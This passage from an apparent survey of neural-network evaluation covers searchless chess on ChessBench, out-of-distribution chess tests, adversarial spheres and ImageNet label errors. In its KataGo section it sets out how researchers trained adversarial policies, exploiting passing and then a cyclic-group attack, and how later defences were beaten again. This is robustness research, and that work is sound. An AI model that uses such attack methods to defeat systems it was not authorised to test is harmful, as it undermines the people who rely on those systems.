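Silver and colleagues started matches against Stockfish from each of the twelve most popular human openings, and AlphaZero won every match convincingly. They take this as a sign that it had mastered "a wide spectrum of chess play". But they also report that AlphaZero had found all twelve openings by itself and played them often in training. The matches therefore show that its skill wasn't confined to one opening. They don't show how well it would play from a position that had never come up in self-play.

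### ChessBench: a network trained to copy Stockfish

ChessBench, a public dataset, makes it easier to check a network's fit because its answers don't change during training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built it in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* from about 530 million different boards, which came from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess in February 2023. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move on every board. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

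A formula turned each score into a win percentage:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × advantage in hundredths of a pawn))

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, and an advantage of three becomes 75%. These percentages are a convention for the answer key and shouldn't be read as the chance that one strong engine would beat another, since Monroe and Chalmers's figure for three pawns was over 99%.

Ruoss and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the bin for a given board and move. To play, a program uses the network to score every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected percentage, without searching further ahead.

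The main test used 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found the whole sequence of moves, and the largest network solved 95.4% of them. The usual approximation gives a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

The network might have seen some puzzles before, so Ruoss and colleagues looked for their starting boards in the training data and found 133 of the 10,000 (1.33%). Even if the network solved all 133 from memory, it solved at least 9,407 of the other 9,867 (95.3%), so repeated boards explain almost none of the score.

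Ruoss and colleagues also collected about 62,000 boards from 1,000 games played a month later. The training data already contained 14.7% of these boards, mostly from the first few moves, when many games are alike. They kept the repeated boards because removing them would have changed the distribution. That is right for estimating how well the network scores boards from ordinary games, but testing whether it does more than remember requires removing them. For instance, a network that chose Stockfish's best move on 70% of all the boards, including every repeated one, would have chosen it on only 65% of the new ones.

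Counting identical boards doesn't reveal near-copies, such as a familiar position with one unimportant pawn moved a square forward. Still, a table of stored boards could not have solved these puzzles, and the network clearly generalizes to new boards from the same kind of play. Networks with 7 million parameters or more overfit when Ruoss and colleagues trained them on only 10,000 games, but not when they used 100,000.

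In a smaller experiment with a 9-million-parameter network, the variety of boards mattered much more than the accuracy of the labels. With the same oracle, sampling all the different boards equally gave a puzzle score of 83.3%, but the score fell to 49.9% when common boards appeared as often as they do in real games. Giving Stockfish ten times as long to score each move made no clear difference.

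### The gap to the oracle, and mistakes in the set-up

The largest network was weaker than Stockfish. It failed 460 of the 10,000 puzzles, while Stockfish, run the same way as for labelling, failed about 20. In a tournament between programs, the network had an Elo rating of 2299 and Stockfish had 2711. A player rated d points below an opponent should score about 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. The network, rated 412 points lower, should therefore take about 8.5 points from 100 games against Stockfish.

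A better training method may narrow the gap. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained to predict values did better when they predicted probabilities for a set of bins instead of a single number. They report that in searchless chess, this change narrowed the gap between a network of the same size and Stockfish by 70%. ChessBench already uses this method, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger networks would close the rest of the gap.

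Two other failures came from how the problem was set up. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. The network receives only the current board, so it cannot tell a first occurrence from a third. Two games can reach the same board with different histories, and a move that wins in one may allow a draw in the other, so no function of the board alone can be right in both. More training cannot fix this, and the test error doesn't reveal it, because Stockfish also scored each board without its history.

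The other failure concerned positions that the network was winning easily. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded every such win as 100%. The top bin also includes any advantage above about 13 pawns. A move that mates in three turns and a move that mates in five therefore get the same score. The network may switch plans from one move to the next, so it sometimes fails to finish a won game and can even lose it. A network could match these scores perfectly and still play badly, because they don't show which win is quicker.

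Ruoss and colleagues dealt with both problems when the network played on Lichess. A program checked whether a move would cause a third repetition, and if so set that move's score to 50%. When the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish confirmed that the position was won, Stockfish chose among those five.

### Two ratings for one player

With these additions, the largest network had a Lichess rating of 2895 over 174 fast games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Its rating over 228 games against other programs on the site was 2299. With that many games, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 596-point difference.

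They offer several possible reasons. People usually resign when they are clearly losing, while programs play on and give the network chances to spoil a won game. Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so people and programs have largely separate ratings, and a rating of 2895 may not mean the same thing in both groups. The network also makes occasional tactical blunders, which programs may punish more reliably. Strong players who studied its games found that it had an aggressive style that people struggled to counter, and thought that it usually lost to programs because of a single blunder.

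The network was the same in both cases, but the opponents led it into different positions and exploited different mistakes. "Grandmaster level" fairly describes its results in fast games against people on Lichess but not its results against programs, and Ruoss and colleagues limit the claim in the same way.

### The network and the whole system

AlphaZero combines a network with a search, and Ruoss and colleagues tested the parts separately. "Policy only" means playing the move the policy gives the highest probability. "Value only" means trying each legal move and choosing the one that leads to the best value. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method.

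| Player | Simulations per move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | none | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full system | 400 | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | none | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full system | 400 | 2858 | 99.6% |
| 270-million-parameter ChessBench network | none | 2299 | 95.4% |

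AlphaZero's policy is 693 Elo points below the full system, so it should score about two points in 100 games against it. The pattern is the same in Go, where AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. When people say that a neural network plays at a superhuman level, they usually mean the whole system. McGrath and colleagues specify that AlphaZero is superhuman "when the network is paired with Monte Carlo tree search".

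Silver and colleagues suggest that search helps so much partly because averaging over many positions tends to cancel the errors in the network's values. If each value were off by 0.2 in a random direction, the average of 400 independent values would typically be off by only 0.01. But if the network misjudges a whole type of position in the same way, and every line of play leads to positions of that type, the average will be just as wrong. Where search reaches the end of a game, it can also replace the network's estimate with an exact result.

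Puzzle scores can hide the difference between a network and a system. The scores of AlphaZero with search and the ChessBench network differ by much less than the margin of error, but the network's rating is 171 points lower. By the Elo formula, the network should score only about 27 points in 100 games against AlphaZero. A game requires many good moves in a row, including in quiet positions with no single winning idea to find.

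The ChessBench player is also a system, though a simpler one, because a separate program supplies the legal moves. Without that program, the kind of network that scores moves would choose a legal move on only 0.5% of test boards. Its training data included no scores for illegal moves, so training did not constrain the scores it gives them. A network trained to name Stockfish's best move chose a legal one 99.5% of the time, because all its training answers were legal. The low figure therefore comes from the first network's training task, not from a limit on what transformers can learn about the rules.

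Ruoss and colleagues argue more broadly that the results support seeing transformers as a way to approximate algorithms in general, more than as "mere" recognizers of statistical patterns. The evidence for this broader claim is weaker. The network approximates many of the scores that Stockfish's search produces, on boards like those in human games. But similar scores don't show that the network follows a similar procedure, just as two networks can give the same answers on a whole chess database for different reasons. Settling that would require examining the network's internal workings or testing it on boards where the two procedures should give different scores.

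### Searchless chess since ChessBench

Among the players without search in ChessBench's own tournament, Leela's value output alone was rated 119 points higher than the ChessBench network. Monroe and Chalmers trained a slightly smaller network, with 243 million parameters, on fixed targets from 500 million self-play games left over from an older system's training run. Playing by policy alone, it matched the ChessBench network on puzzles and was rated 48 points higher, with about a thirtieth of the computation. This is another case where inductive bias made up for size. Monroe and Chalmers attribute much of the result to how their network represents the relations between squares, which suits the long diagonals and knight's moves of chess better than simple distance would.

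*Chessformer* (2026) takes this design further, with a 191-million-parameter network that learned from Leela. When its developers put the network into the full Leela program, the program won several leading computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. Those wins came from the network combined with search, and the paper separately measures the network's strength without search.

Some recent claims about networks without search rest on less evidence. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) takes the description "grandmaster-level" from the Leela project. Its own tests used checkmate puzzles and five games against one person rated above 2100. The network won all five games. A player rated 2300, well below the usual level of a grandmaster, would score about 76% on average against an opponent rated 2100. Ignoring draws, such a player would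 win all five games about a quarter of the time, so the result is consistent with grandmaster strength but is very weak evidence for it.

Nearly all of these tests used positions from ordinary play or from puzzles. The rules of chess also apply to boards that no sensible game would produce, and an engine can score those too. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses such boards to test a network trained on scores from Stockfish 17. Other researchers have tried altered versions of chess or searched for positions that defeat strong Go programs.

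## Checking unusual inputs when the rule is known

Because the rules of chess cover every possible board, a tester can try a network on boards unlike any in its training data and still check with certainty whether its moves are legal. Testers can construct a shift by choosing a kind of board that the training data left out, sampling such boards, and measuring the error. The usual margins of error apply, but the result describes only the kind of board they chose. Testers can also search for failures by trying inputs and keeping whatever makes the network do worse. A single confirmed failure proves that failures exist but doesn't show how common they are, and a search that finds none may have missed them because it was poorly done.

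These methods test different claims. A claim about the average case concerns R(f), the average loss over some distribution. A claim about the worst case concerns

W(f) = the largest loss of f on any input that someone could present

With the 0-or-1 loss, W(f) is 1 if the network gets even one of those inputs wrong, however small R(f) is. Every strong chess or Go program fails by that standard, because none plays perfectly. More useful measures for games are how much effort an opponent needs to find a weakness and how often the opponent then wins.

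### Boards that training left out

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Anna Mészáros, Patrik Reizinger and Ferenc Huszár tested a chess model under several distribution shifts. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million ChessBench boards to predict the move that Stockfish 16 had scored highest. Before training, they removed every board where a player had more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These boards, 0.43% of the total, can arise only after a promotion, when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. Some promotions stayed in the data, because a pawn that replaces a captured queen leaves a normal set of pieces.

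They then tested the network on about 1,000 boards of each of these kinds:

| Test boards | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary boards from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Boards from games, surplus pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Boards from games, same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
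| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Chess960 is a chess variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, within certain limits and identically for both sides. On the most extreme boards, White has two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights, and Black has only a king.

The network had 1,968 possible outputs, most of them illegal on any given board, and no program filtered its choices, so even 90.2% is far above chance. On the unseen kinds of puzzle it made four illegal moves in 1,000. Each time it moved a pinned piece, which can't move because it shields its king. There were 342 puzzles with a pinned piece, so its moves usually followed this rule too.

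The small fall in agreement on puzzles, from 70.5% to 67.7%, could be chance, since two samples of 1,000 can easily differ by four points. The larger falls are real, but they're harder to interpret than the legality scores because Stockfish only approximates the best move. Mészáros and colleagues scored the moves with Stockfish 17, a newer version than the one that supplied the training answers. On 100 ordinary boards, Stockfish 17 chose the stored answer only 63 times. Ordinary positions often have several good moves, so disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake. Stockfish 17 found the right first move 99.2% of the time on puzzles, which have one clearly best move.

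The 2% figure needs the same caution, because White probably has many winning moves with a dozen knights and rooks against a bare king, and the test counted only one as correct. But the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten on only 13.8% of these boards, so there is little sign that its moves followed a plan.

High scores can also mislead. On Chess960 starting positions, the network's move was in Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. But a player has at most 20 legal first moves there, and both programs rarely chose the eight that push a pawn one square. If Stockfish's top ten came only from the other twelve, a random pick from those twelve would be in it 83% of the time.

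Rules probably carried over better than strategy because most of them are local. Whether a knight can jump from one square to another depends mainly on those two squares, and the training positions had knights in every part of the board. A position with fifteen knights is a new combination of pieces, but the same rule applies. The best move depends on how all the pieces interact, so habits from ordinary games may no longer be right. For example, the network advanced the c-pawn or the d-pawn two squares in 695 of the 959 Chess960 positions, as players often do in standard chess, while Stockfish did so in 267. The legality test is also more lenient, because a position usually has dozens of legal moves but only one that Stockfish ranks first.

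The results were similar in whole games. The network played 500 games of each variant against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels. It came third of the six players in standard chess, with 61% of the points, and fifth in Chess960, with 36%. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network came last, with 15%, against a version of Stockfish adapted to such variants. Even so, 96% of its moves in Horde were legal.

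The network's drop in strength in Chess960 seems to disappear on Lichess, where it was rated 1550 in fast standard games and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also play worse in Chess960, because they can't use openings they have memorised, whereas Stockfish searches in the same way in both variants. A rating compares a player with others in the same variant, so it can stay the same if everyone plays worse.

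This is plausible, but the Lichess games can't confirm it because the network faced different kinds of opponents in the two variants. In standard chess, 14% of the opponents were people, the opponents' average rating was 1572, and the network scored 44.5%. In Chess960, 57% were people, the average rating was 2041, and the network scored 30%. The tournament is better evidence of how much the shift weakened the network's play, because the opponents there were of the same kind in both variants.

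### Errors that 20 million test points missed

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), first called *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested whether a network can have hidden failures when its target is much simpler than chess. They chose about the simplest exact rule available. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The network has to tell which sphere a point is on, and the point's distance from the centre always gives the right answer.

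An ordinary ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere. At 95% confidence, its error rate is therefore below about 1 in 7 million.

A program then searched for errors by moving a random point in small steps that raised the network's loss. It rescaled the point after each step to keep it on its sphere, so the right answer never changed. The errors it found were close to typical points. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error it found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

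On a high-dimensional sphere, errors can be rare and still lie close to almost every point. On the unit sphere in n dimensions, a random point's coordinate along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.045 when n is 500, so almost all of the sphere is near the "equator" for that direction. If the errors fill a cap around the pole that covers 1% of the sphere, the cap begins 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of about 0.10. A typical point is then only about 0.10 from an error, compared with about 1.3 on a three-dimensional sphere.

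Gilmer and colleagues prove that errors are furthest from typical points when they form a cap. Even a cap covering one ten-millionth of the sphere begins at a height of only 0.23. So on this problem, any network has errors close to typical inputs unless it makes extraordinarily few errors or none.

A network designed for the problem can have none. It squares its intermediate values, and its decision depends on whether

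α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and training determines the α's. The network is right everywhere if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data, every α ended up in that range. With only a million training points, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than 60% of its α's were outside the range.

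A random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the α's that are too large offset those that are too small. But if one α is 1.2, the sum for the point one unit along that axis is also 1.2, and the network classifies it as on the outer sphere when it is on the inner one. A random sample will almost never include such a point.

More training can introduce errors. Gilmer and colleagues started the network from settings that classified every point correctly and continued training. The average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps the search could find misclassified points.

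*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method, which avoids the problem by linking any two points that are closer together than a chosen threshold. Points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart and points on the outer one about 1.84, so the right threshold links only the inner points. The paper argues that this gives a nearly perfect classifier from a modest amount of data, even when someone searches for errors. Standard networks still had errors on the same kind of data when *Distance Learner* (2022) searched for them. An exact rule lets a tester confirm an error with certainty, but the network may have learned a slightly different rule, and a sample of inputs may never reveal the difference.

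### How an adversary beats KataGo

In a game, an attacker can reach a position only through legal moves against an opponent who is trying to win. One might reasonably expect this to protect a strong Go program, especially one trained by self-play, which has faced an opponent throughout training.

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2023, learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did.

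In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, called the adversary, to beat KataGo. They used AlphaZero's method with two changes. First, the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learns only from its own moves. Second, when the adversary's search reaches KataGo's turn, it uses KataGo's network to predict the move. The attackers must therefore be able to run KataGo on positions of their choice, but they don't need to see its parameters.

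The adversary started with random parameters and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning often enough. Once it could beat the latest version, they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first weakness it found involved passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner, left a few stones in KataGo's much larger area, and passed. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, those stray stones stopped most of the area from counting, so KataGo lost if it passed too. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), a plainer account from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, reports that some Go players doubted this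 was a real exploit, since two people would have agreed that KataGo had won. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the patched version and found the cyclic attack. The adversary makes a small, weak group and leads KataGo to surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as even an amateur would, but it usually plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

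The adversary ran 600 simulations per move in all of these games:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. Running ten million takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 points, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance. More search helps KataGo, but it still loses most games, probably because the search relies on a network that misjudges this whole type of position.

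By the Elo formula, a player who wins 97.3% of games is about 620 points stronger than the opponent. Yet Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat the adversary convincingly. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, says the test was imperfect because the adversary was predicting his moves as if he were KataGo. Still, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, and a novice beats the adversary. Elo can't represent this circle because it puts every player on a single scale. The circle is also the main evidence that the adversary found a particular weakness in KataGo and isn't just a better player.

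People can also use the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then played the attack without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. So the attack is a general strategy that a person can adapt to new games, rather than a fixed sequence of moves that triggers a fault.

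The attack also works on other Go programs. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but CHAI points out that even the best human players would struggle to win 1%. The adversary was also still predicting KataGo's moves instead of those of the program it was playing. Pelrine beat Leela Zero himself, and other people have beaten FineArt and Sai with the same strategy.

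KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that so many programs share the flaw because they use convolutional networks, which build up a view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Such a network can learn a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, and this method fails on large rings. A comment under the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* adds that judging rings correctly would take a more complex method that is harder to learn. Large rings whose safety is in doubt probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so a network gains little by learning the more complex method. Small rings are no problem because they are common and fit inside a neighbourhood.

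The sphere classifier makes errors that a random sample is unlikely to include. KataGo misjudges a whole family of positions that a person can recognise and describe, but an ordinary test sample gives almost no sign of this problem either.

### Defences stop the attacks they know

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions in the middle of a cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo ran only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 simulations per move, still using a slightly altered version of the cyclic attack.

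Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest with later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The table shows how often the best cyclic adversary for each defence won:

| Defence | KataGo at 4,096 simulations | KataGo at 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 97% | not reported |
| Cyclic positions in training, to May 2023 | 47% | not reported |
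| The same, to December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | not reported | 78% |

The May 2024 network had trained on cyclic positions for well over a year, including some from the adversary that beat its predecessor. The adversary that won 56% of games against it builds a larger, longer ring. Training that adversary took about 9% as much total computation as training KataGo. The win rates in the middle rows aren't evidence of a trend, because they also depend on how much effort went into each attack.

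Tseng and colleagues also found an attack with no ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. One of KataGo's inputs marks moves that break this rule, so the network had the information it needed. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

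In the nine-round defence, KataGo and the adversary took turns training against each other. The final KataGo network usually beat every earlier adversary, but a new adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the computation used to train that network, won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations. At 4,096 simulations, the new adversary won only 4%. The defence also made KataGo weaker in normal play. With both networks at 4,096 simulations, it lost 66% of games to the 2022 network it had started from.

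The last row tests Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that with 32,768 simulations per move it played at the level of top humans. It still lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it, though training the adversary took more than four times as much computation as training the transformer. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits the weaknesses they share. *ResTNet* (2024) combines the two designs and reports a significantly lower success rate for the cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe the combined network as more robust but still vulnerable.

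A 2025 version of Tseng and colleagues' paper concludes that none of the three defences withstands an attacker who adapts to it. *Position* (2025), a broader review of defences, describes the same cycle elsewhere in machine learning, in which researchers build a defence against one attack and another attack gets past it. Searching for failures also takes less computation than it used to. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches, without training an adversary, for situations where a game-playing system fails.

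These results don't prove that a robust Go program is impossible. Defending against a fixed attack takes little computation, and Wang and colleagues found that each additional percentage point of wins took more computation against the defended networks than against the original. They think much more of the same training might make attacks require too much computation to find. In the nine-round experiment, however, the attacks used 18 times as much computation as the defences, so collecting enough attacks to train on would take a lot of it. KataGo's training also seems to have taught it more about particular rings than about rings in general, whereas people who learn to defend against one version can handle the others with little extra effort.

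### Is KataGo superhuman?

After Pelrine's wins, people disagreed about whether to call such programs superhuman. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of deep learning, reports in his newsletter post *David beats Go-liath* that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top program. Marcus takes this as a reminder that we can never be sure such systems will extend what they know to new circumstances. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the attack paper, who told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty" in calling machines superhuman.

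The forum post made a stronger claim. It was first titled *Go has been un-solved*, but readers objected that a game is "solved" only when its perfect play is known. The author then retitled it, claiming instead that there are probably no superhuman Go programs because strong human players can beat the best ones.

Defenders of the label reply that a computer found the strategy by playing a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness. Most human champions would also look beatable if an opponent could practise against an exact copy of them for months.

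The objection has some force, but chess professionals also use computers to find flaws in an opponent's favourite openings, and the player still gets the credit for the win. The simplicity of the strategy matters more than who found it. Normally only another very strong player could exploit a flaw in a world champion's play, but the cyclic attack works for an adversary that loses to novices.

Tseng and colleagues offer a test that doesn't depend on who found the weakness. In it, an all-knowing observer can hand any of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program isn't "human-robust" if that person could consistently and deliberately get a much better result without the benefit of hindsight. KataGo fails this test because an amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the small group inside the ring. The standard is demanding, since the person doesn't have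 to notice when help is needed. But a program can still meet it while losing to a stronger player, as long as a person of ordinary skill wouldn't have avoided the loss.

Scientific American reports that Adam Gleave, who worked on the attack, has started saying "typically superhuman". Wu says strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Both descriptions fit the evidence better than "superhuman" alone. KataGo at normal settings beats every opponent who doesn't know about the rings.

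Even the claim about average performance depends on the opponents. When large rings came up in fewer than one natural game in a thousand, the flaw had almost no effect on KataGo's results against people. After the attack was published, any opponent could learn it from a video and build a ring in every game. KataGo's network hadn't changed, but its earlier record against people no longer predicted its future results against them.

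## Checking the fit when people supply the right answers

The rules of Go settled who had won each of KataGo's games, but people have to supply the right answers for photographs, which takes far more work. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) rechecked about half of a set of 50,000 photographs. They divided the work into 37,988 small tasks and had five people do each one, which produced about 190,000 answers. By comparison, the chess engine Stockfish supplied 15.3 billion scores for ChessBench. Developers can train another network to imitate people's judgements and use its answers instead, but then they have to check those answers against people's.

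People also disagree, and some images have no settled answer, for example whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had to decide such questions while relabelling ImageNet for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They first asked their annotators to mark every object, but the labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so they changed the rule to cover only what stands out at first sight. Such rules determine which answers count as right, so whoever runs the labelling decides part of the target function.

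### What an ImageNet label records

ImageNet's makers took their 1,000 classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. To find pictures for the class "whippet", for example, they queried image search engines for "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and then for translations into languages such as Chinese and Spanish (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Each picture therefore had a proposed label before anyone on the project looked at it.

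Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then checked the candidate pictures. They saw a grid of pictures for one class, with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and selected those that contained the object. The makers told them to ignore clutter and other objects. A picture stayed in the dataset if a convincing majority selected it, and the number of votes required depended on the class. A picture might need five votes to count as a Burmese cat, but fewer to count as a cat.

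Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that the workers never chose between classes and didn't know what the other classes were. A worker who sees a terrier and the question "Norfolk terrier?" will probably say yes, even though ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds. A label therefore means that a search engine returned the picture for a word and most workers agreed that the word applied.

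Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 of the photographs and asked workers the same yes-or-no question about several plausible labels for each. For nearly 40% of the images, workers selected some other label at least as often as the official one. When new workers saw the likely labels side by side and picked the main object, their choice matched the official label on only about 80% of images. Of the 10,000 photographs, 2,156 contained objects from several classes, and in 650 of these most workers chose a main object other than the labeled one.

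### How many labels are wrong

Estimates of ImageNet's label error rate range from 0.3% to 12%, largely because the checkers asked different questions. Russakovsky and colleagues found five wrong labels in 1,500 test images, which is plausible if one asks only whether the picture could be what the label says. Mistakes are easier to see next to a better label. For example, Beyer and colleagues show a picture labelled "quill" that is obviously a feather boa once someone suggests it.

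Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, gave people such alternatives. They used a network's predictions to flag 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally use as the test set. Five workers then judged whether each flagged image showed the official class, the network's suggestion, both or neither. For 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the whole set, fewer than three workers chose the official class alone. A majority chose the network's suggestion for 1,428 of these images, both for 597 and neither for 293, while the remaining 598 had no majority answer. Where the majority chose both, the official label was incomplete but not false, and leaving those images out lowers the figure to 4.6%.

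Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators and had them label all 50,000 images from scratch. They estimated that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Of the images, 1,886 (3.8%) contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes, and another 4,150 (8.3%) contained an object from one of the classes, but not the class on the label. They also found objects from several classes in a third of the images, a higher share than any earlier audit had found, partly because they had at first tried to label everything.

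Both older audits probably missed some errors because they used networks to decide which images people should check. Beyer and colleagues kept the official label without review whenever six selected models all agreed with it. If the models had learned the same mistake from the training labels, nobody would have noticed it. For animals, which non-experts find hard to identify, Beyer and colleagues also counted the official label as a sixth vote.

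### A 90% score with 6% wrong labels

Suppose a network's answers match the labels on 9,000 of 10,000 test photographs, so its measured accuracy is 90%. Suppose also that each photograph has one right answer and that 600 of the labels are wrong. The network's true accuracy could be as low as 84%, if it reproduced all 600 wrong labels and so got only 8,400 answers right. It could be as high as 96%, if it gave the right answer for all 600 and they were counted among its 1,000 apparent mistakes.

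A larger test set would reduce the sampling margin, but the six points on either side would remain as long as 6% of the labels were wrong. Checking only the 1,000 apparent mistakes takes relatively little work, but it can only raise the score. Someone must also check the answers that seem right to find the wrong labels that the network reproduced.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, report figures that show both effects in a real network. They relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes and tested EVA-02, a leading classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. It scored 90.13% with the old labels and 90.04% with the new ones, but it was right by both sets of labels on only 84.37% of the images. On another 5.8%, or about 1,800 images, it gave the old label, which the new annotators had rejected. The annotators had rejected the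 old labels of 2,972 images that did show an ImageNet object, so EVA-02 reproduced about 60% of those labels. By the same calculation, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reproduced about 38%.

A network trained on labels from a faulty procedure can learn the procedure's faults. Beyer and colleagues give the example of photographs labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking one of the valid objects at random would match the official label about 30% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time, because they had learned which of several right answers the labelling procedure tended to record. Northcutt and colleagues found that large networks did better than small ones on wrongly labelled images when scored by the original labels, but worse when scored by the corrected ones. This reversal doesn't change the ranking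 of networks on ImageNet as it stands, but it could in a dataset with more errors.

### Rebuilding the test set

Even with accurate labels, a model's score might not hold for new photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to recreate ImageNet's collection process as closely as they could. They gathered photographs from the photo-sharing website Flickr, one of ImageNet's original sources, choosing ones uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions and produced a set of 10,000 new images, known as ImageNetV2.

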